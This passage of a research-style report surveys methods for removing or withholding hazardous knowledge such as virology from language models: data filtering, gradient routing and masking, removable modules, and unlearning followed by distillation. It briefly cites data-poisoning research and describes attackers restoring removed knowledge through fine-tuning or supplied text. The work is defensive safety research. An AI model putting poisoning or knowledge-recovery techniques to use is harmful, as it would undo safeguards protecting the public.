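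Larger models may make filtering more effective. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They measure knowledge of a subject by a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the subject's text equally well / the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 0.6 means the filtered model predicts text on the subject only as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. With larger models, this ratio fell for the subjects left out and stayed near 1 for those kept in. Roland and colleagues think small models get better at any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, while larger models also learn much that is specific to the subject, which a filtered model can't learn from other text.

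*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that filtering works better in larger models. Its method filters single tokens instead of whole documents, which helps when wanted and unwanted facts appear in the same text. In the newsletter's sentence about Teodora Vass and the church, the developer could filter out the words about the oboe and keep those about the roof. With this kind of filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine.

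But the documents a filter misses may be more dangerous in larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in the training data. That research found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed about the same as models grew. If the same holds for missed documents, larger models will need more accurate filters. Roland and colleagues' scaling experiments don't test this, because all their labels were correct.

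### When the model gets the knowledge from a prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering protected against most attacks better than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

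How much this weakness matters depends on what the opponent lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person whose model can search for a document could also find it without the model. That is reassuring if finding the document is the hard part, but less so if the person needs help understanding or applying it, which a capable model can give even if it didn't already know the facts. The weakness can be useful when a model is available only through chat, because the provider could give vetted researchers access to a database of the missing knowledge and withhold it from everyone else.

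Filtering also seems to work better for keeping out knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

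Gradient routing deals with missed documents in another way. The model trains on the dangerous text, but the developer controls which weights learn from it and deletes those weights afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method in three steps, which they call expand, route and ablate:

- Add extra neurons to some of the network's layers.
- Train the network from scratch, but reduce or block learning from the target text in the original neurons of those layers, so that mostly the extra ones learn from it.
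- Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on wanted text to repair any damage.

Routing's main advantage over filtering is that it can work even when the developer hasn't labelled every dangerous document. Cloud and colleagues found that the chosen weights also take up related knowledge that nobody labelled, an effect they call absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento". In another, they tried to remove knowledge of stories about forests and trees from a small model. When they had labelled only some of these stories, routing worked better than filtering out the labelled ones.

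Selective gradient masking, developed by Shilov and colleagues, is a later version. It reserves a small part of every layer for the target and treats each text according to its label:

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as safe | Shared weights only | Shared weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

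For target text, the method calculates all the gradients, then sets those for the shared weights to zero before the update. Cloud and colleagues instead blocked gradients on their way back through the network, which also disturbed learning in other weights and let some target knowledge into the shared ones. The method also trains on safe text with the reserved weights switched off. This prepares the model for the last step, when the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

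Absorption happens because of how gradient descent divides learning between features. Ghosal and colleagues analysed this division for memorised text. If an unlabelled dangerous text activates the reserved features three times as strongly as the shared ones, the reserved features receive 90% of the learning. Correctly labelled texts create this difference in activation early in training, and each unlabelled dangerous text then reinforces it.

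Shilov and colleagues measured how much still leaks into the shared weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the target and left some Spanish stories unlabelled. They define leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model knew as much Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, the method made the model worse at English. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model was about as good at English as a filtered model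 that had completed 80% of its training.

The gradients partly confirm the explanation. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. But the shared weights changed by similar amounts for both languages, which is hard to reconcile with the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect the direction of the changes matters more than their size.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

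Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They used labels from Wikipedia's own classifier, which assigned one topic to each article, so articles on other topics still contained some biology. They compared masking with a mild filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

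After masking, the model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the three related subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the mildly filtered one. Even the mild filter, which removed no articles on these subjects, made the model worse at them than no filter did. Some loss of knowledge in related subjects therefore seems hard to avoid. Masking also made training on general knowledge 5–6% less efficient.

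The researchers then trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Mild filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The model treated with RMU recovered after training on about a tenth of that amount, whereas the model trained with masking needed about two thirds. This is good evidence that masking left far less biology in the weights, though an opponent with enough suitable text could still restore it. The models were too small for a meaningful test on WMDP, so these results only show how well they predict text, not what they could help someone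 do.

### Several versions from one training run

Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always learns, and the shared weights learn only some of the time. Letting the shared weights learn more often improves the model's knowledge of virology but makes that knowledge harder to separate. When the model trains on general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it.

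An 800-million-parameter GRAM model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It nearly matched five separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. Switching the four modules on and off gives 16 combinations of subjects. A provider could serve virologists with the virology module on and everyone else with it off. The developer of an open-weight model could delete the module before release.

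When the labels were complete, a simpler method worked about as well. It trains a model without the sensitive subjects, then trains a separate LoRA adapter, a set of small added matrices, on each one. But missing labels weaken this method, just as they weaken filtering. With half the labels missing, the compute ratio on subjects that should have been absent was 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, and 0.60 for GRAM.

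In 2026 this was still research rather than a safeguard in a released model. Two of the researchers who developed GRAM work at Anthropic, which also provided computing power for the larger experiments. Roland and colleagues say that using the method in production would take considerable effort, and they don't know whether later stages, such as training a model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation. They also acknowledge that if a dangerous capability overlaps enough with a wanted one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them.

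### Training a new model on an unlearned model's outputs

Filtering and routing come too late for a model that has already been trained. Its developer can instead use unlearning to suppress the target knowledge, then train a new network to copy the model's output probabilities, a process called distillation. Lee and colleagues found that the hidden knowledge then stays behind in the old weights.

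An information argument explains why. Let Y be the removed fact, T the old model's outputs during distillation and S the new model's weights. The new network starts from random weights and learns only from T. If neither the starting weights nor the texts used as prompts contain any information about Y, then

I(S; Y) ≤ I(T; Y)

where I is mutual information. An internal state may carry the answer in a direction that never affects the output, but then the new network has no way to learn it.

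The outputs may still reveal the fact. Suppose unlearning has lowered the probability of "oboe" for Teodora Vass from 0.90 to 0.10, while every other instrument has a probability of 0.02. A network that copies these probabilities accurately will also learn that the oboe is the most likely instrument. Distillation therefore removes knowledge that the outputs don't reveal, but not latent knowledge that repeated sampling could uncover. It also passes on damage from unlearning. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, RMU left the old model with only 62% accuracy on the problems it was still meant to solve, compared with 80% for another method, and the network distilled after RMU had weaker results.

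Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, called UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the old model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 the copy is intact, and with α = β = 1 it is a new random network. A higher α leaves less hidden knowledge to recover but requires more training to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO took 60–80% as much computation as full retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

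This compute is in addition to what the original training run used. If a full training run takes 1 unit of compute, the total is 1.6–1.8, compared with about 1 for a developer who filters from the start and 2 for one who trains a model, discovers the problem and starts again. Many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, and unlearning first adds little compute for them.

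The 60–80% figure comes from tests of broad skills in small models. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the method slowed relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.9% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient repair, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

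### Adapting removal to what makes a fact sticky

A developer who can't afford to train a new model can at least adapt the removal method to the knowledge being removed. Krishnan and colleagues concluded from their work on frequency that unlearning methods should take the training data into account. AdaPop, a method from 2026, does this by weighting unlearning by popularity.

In the simplified memory, removing a fact takes about as many steps as there were exposures to it. If a developer weights all the target facts equally, the rare ones will be gone long before the common ones, and further training on the rare ones will only damage other knowledge. Giving common facts more weight would remove all the targets at about the same time.

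The method would need a suitable measure of popularity, though, and nobody has published counts for dangerous facts. The weighting could also emphasize the wrong facts. When Borisiuk and colleagues used gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the popular facts disappeared faster than the rare ones. And weighting changes only how strongly the training affects each fact, which gives no reason to expect the removal to last longer.

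Measuring difficulty in the model itself would make counts unnecessary. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a score that rates an example as hard to remove if disturbing the model hardly changes its prediction for that example. The paper also asks whether the score can improve existing methods. But Cheng and colleagues' circuit-based score gave different results from a score of this type.

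Developers could also make later removal easier by rewriting the training text so that the knowledge they are likely to remove is in separate sentences, as Wu and colleagues suggested. Nobody seems to have tried this on a full pretraining dataset. A language model would have to rewrite at least every document that might contain such knowledge, and the model trained on the rewritten text would learn any errors introduced.

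O'Brien and colleagues tried a more drastic kind of rewriting. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write false versions of the biology papers and mixed them into the last stage of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would make the true ones harder to learn. The false papers slightly slowed relearning but gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better. This result doesn't count against Wu and colleagues' proposal, which keeps the facts true, but it shows that rewritten text can have unexpected effects.

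### Which cause each intervention avoids

The entries in this table combine experimental results with inferences from the mechanisms. The last column lists narrower measures aimed at one cause.

| Cause of stickiness | Data filtering | Removable weights | Unlearning, then distillation | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent repetition | Avoided if few copies get through | Mostly avoided, even with some labels missing | Avoided if the unlearned model's outputs don't reveal the fact | Weighting by popularity |
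| Many wordings or languages | Avoided where the filter recognises them | Partly avoided through absorption | Avoided only for forms that unlearning suppressed | Removal in several wordings or languages |
| Text shared with wanted facts | Wanted facts lost with the document | Wanted facts may be deleted with the target | Damage from unlearning passed on | Filtering single tokens, or separate sentences |
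| Similar representations | Some loss of related subjects | Separation may be incomplete | Damage from unlearning passed on | None tested here |
| Logical inference | Not avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided | Removing premises as well |
| Hidden traces in the weights | Avoided for material filtered out | Mostly avoided | Avoided if the outputs carry no trace | None tested here |

None of the three main approaches stops a model from inferring a missing detail from the scientific knowledge it still has. These experiments did not measure how often this happens, and they used models that were much weaker at reasoning than the leading models of 2026.

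Filtering and routing also require the developer to choose the target before pretraining, so they suit subjects that experts already recognise as dangerous, such as parts of virology. They don't help if someone discovers a danger after release, or if a person asks a company to delete her phone number from a trained model. In those cases, the developer can apply unlearning and then distil the model, or retrain it without the material.
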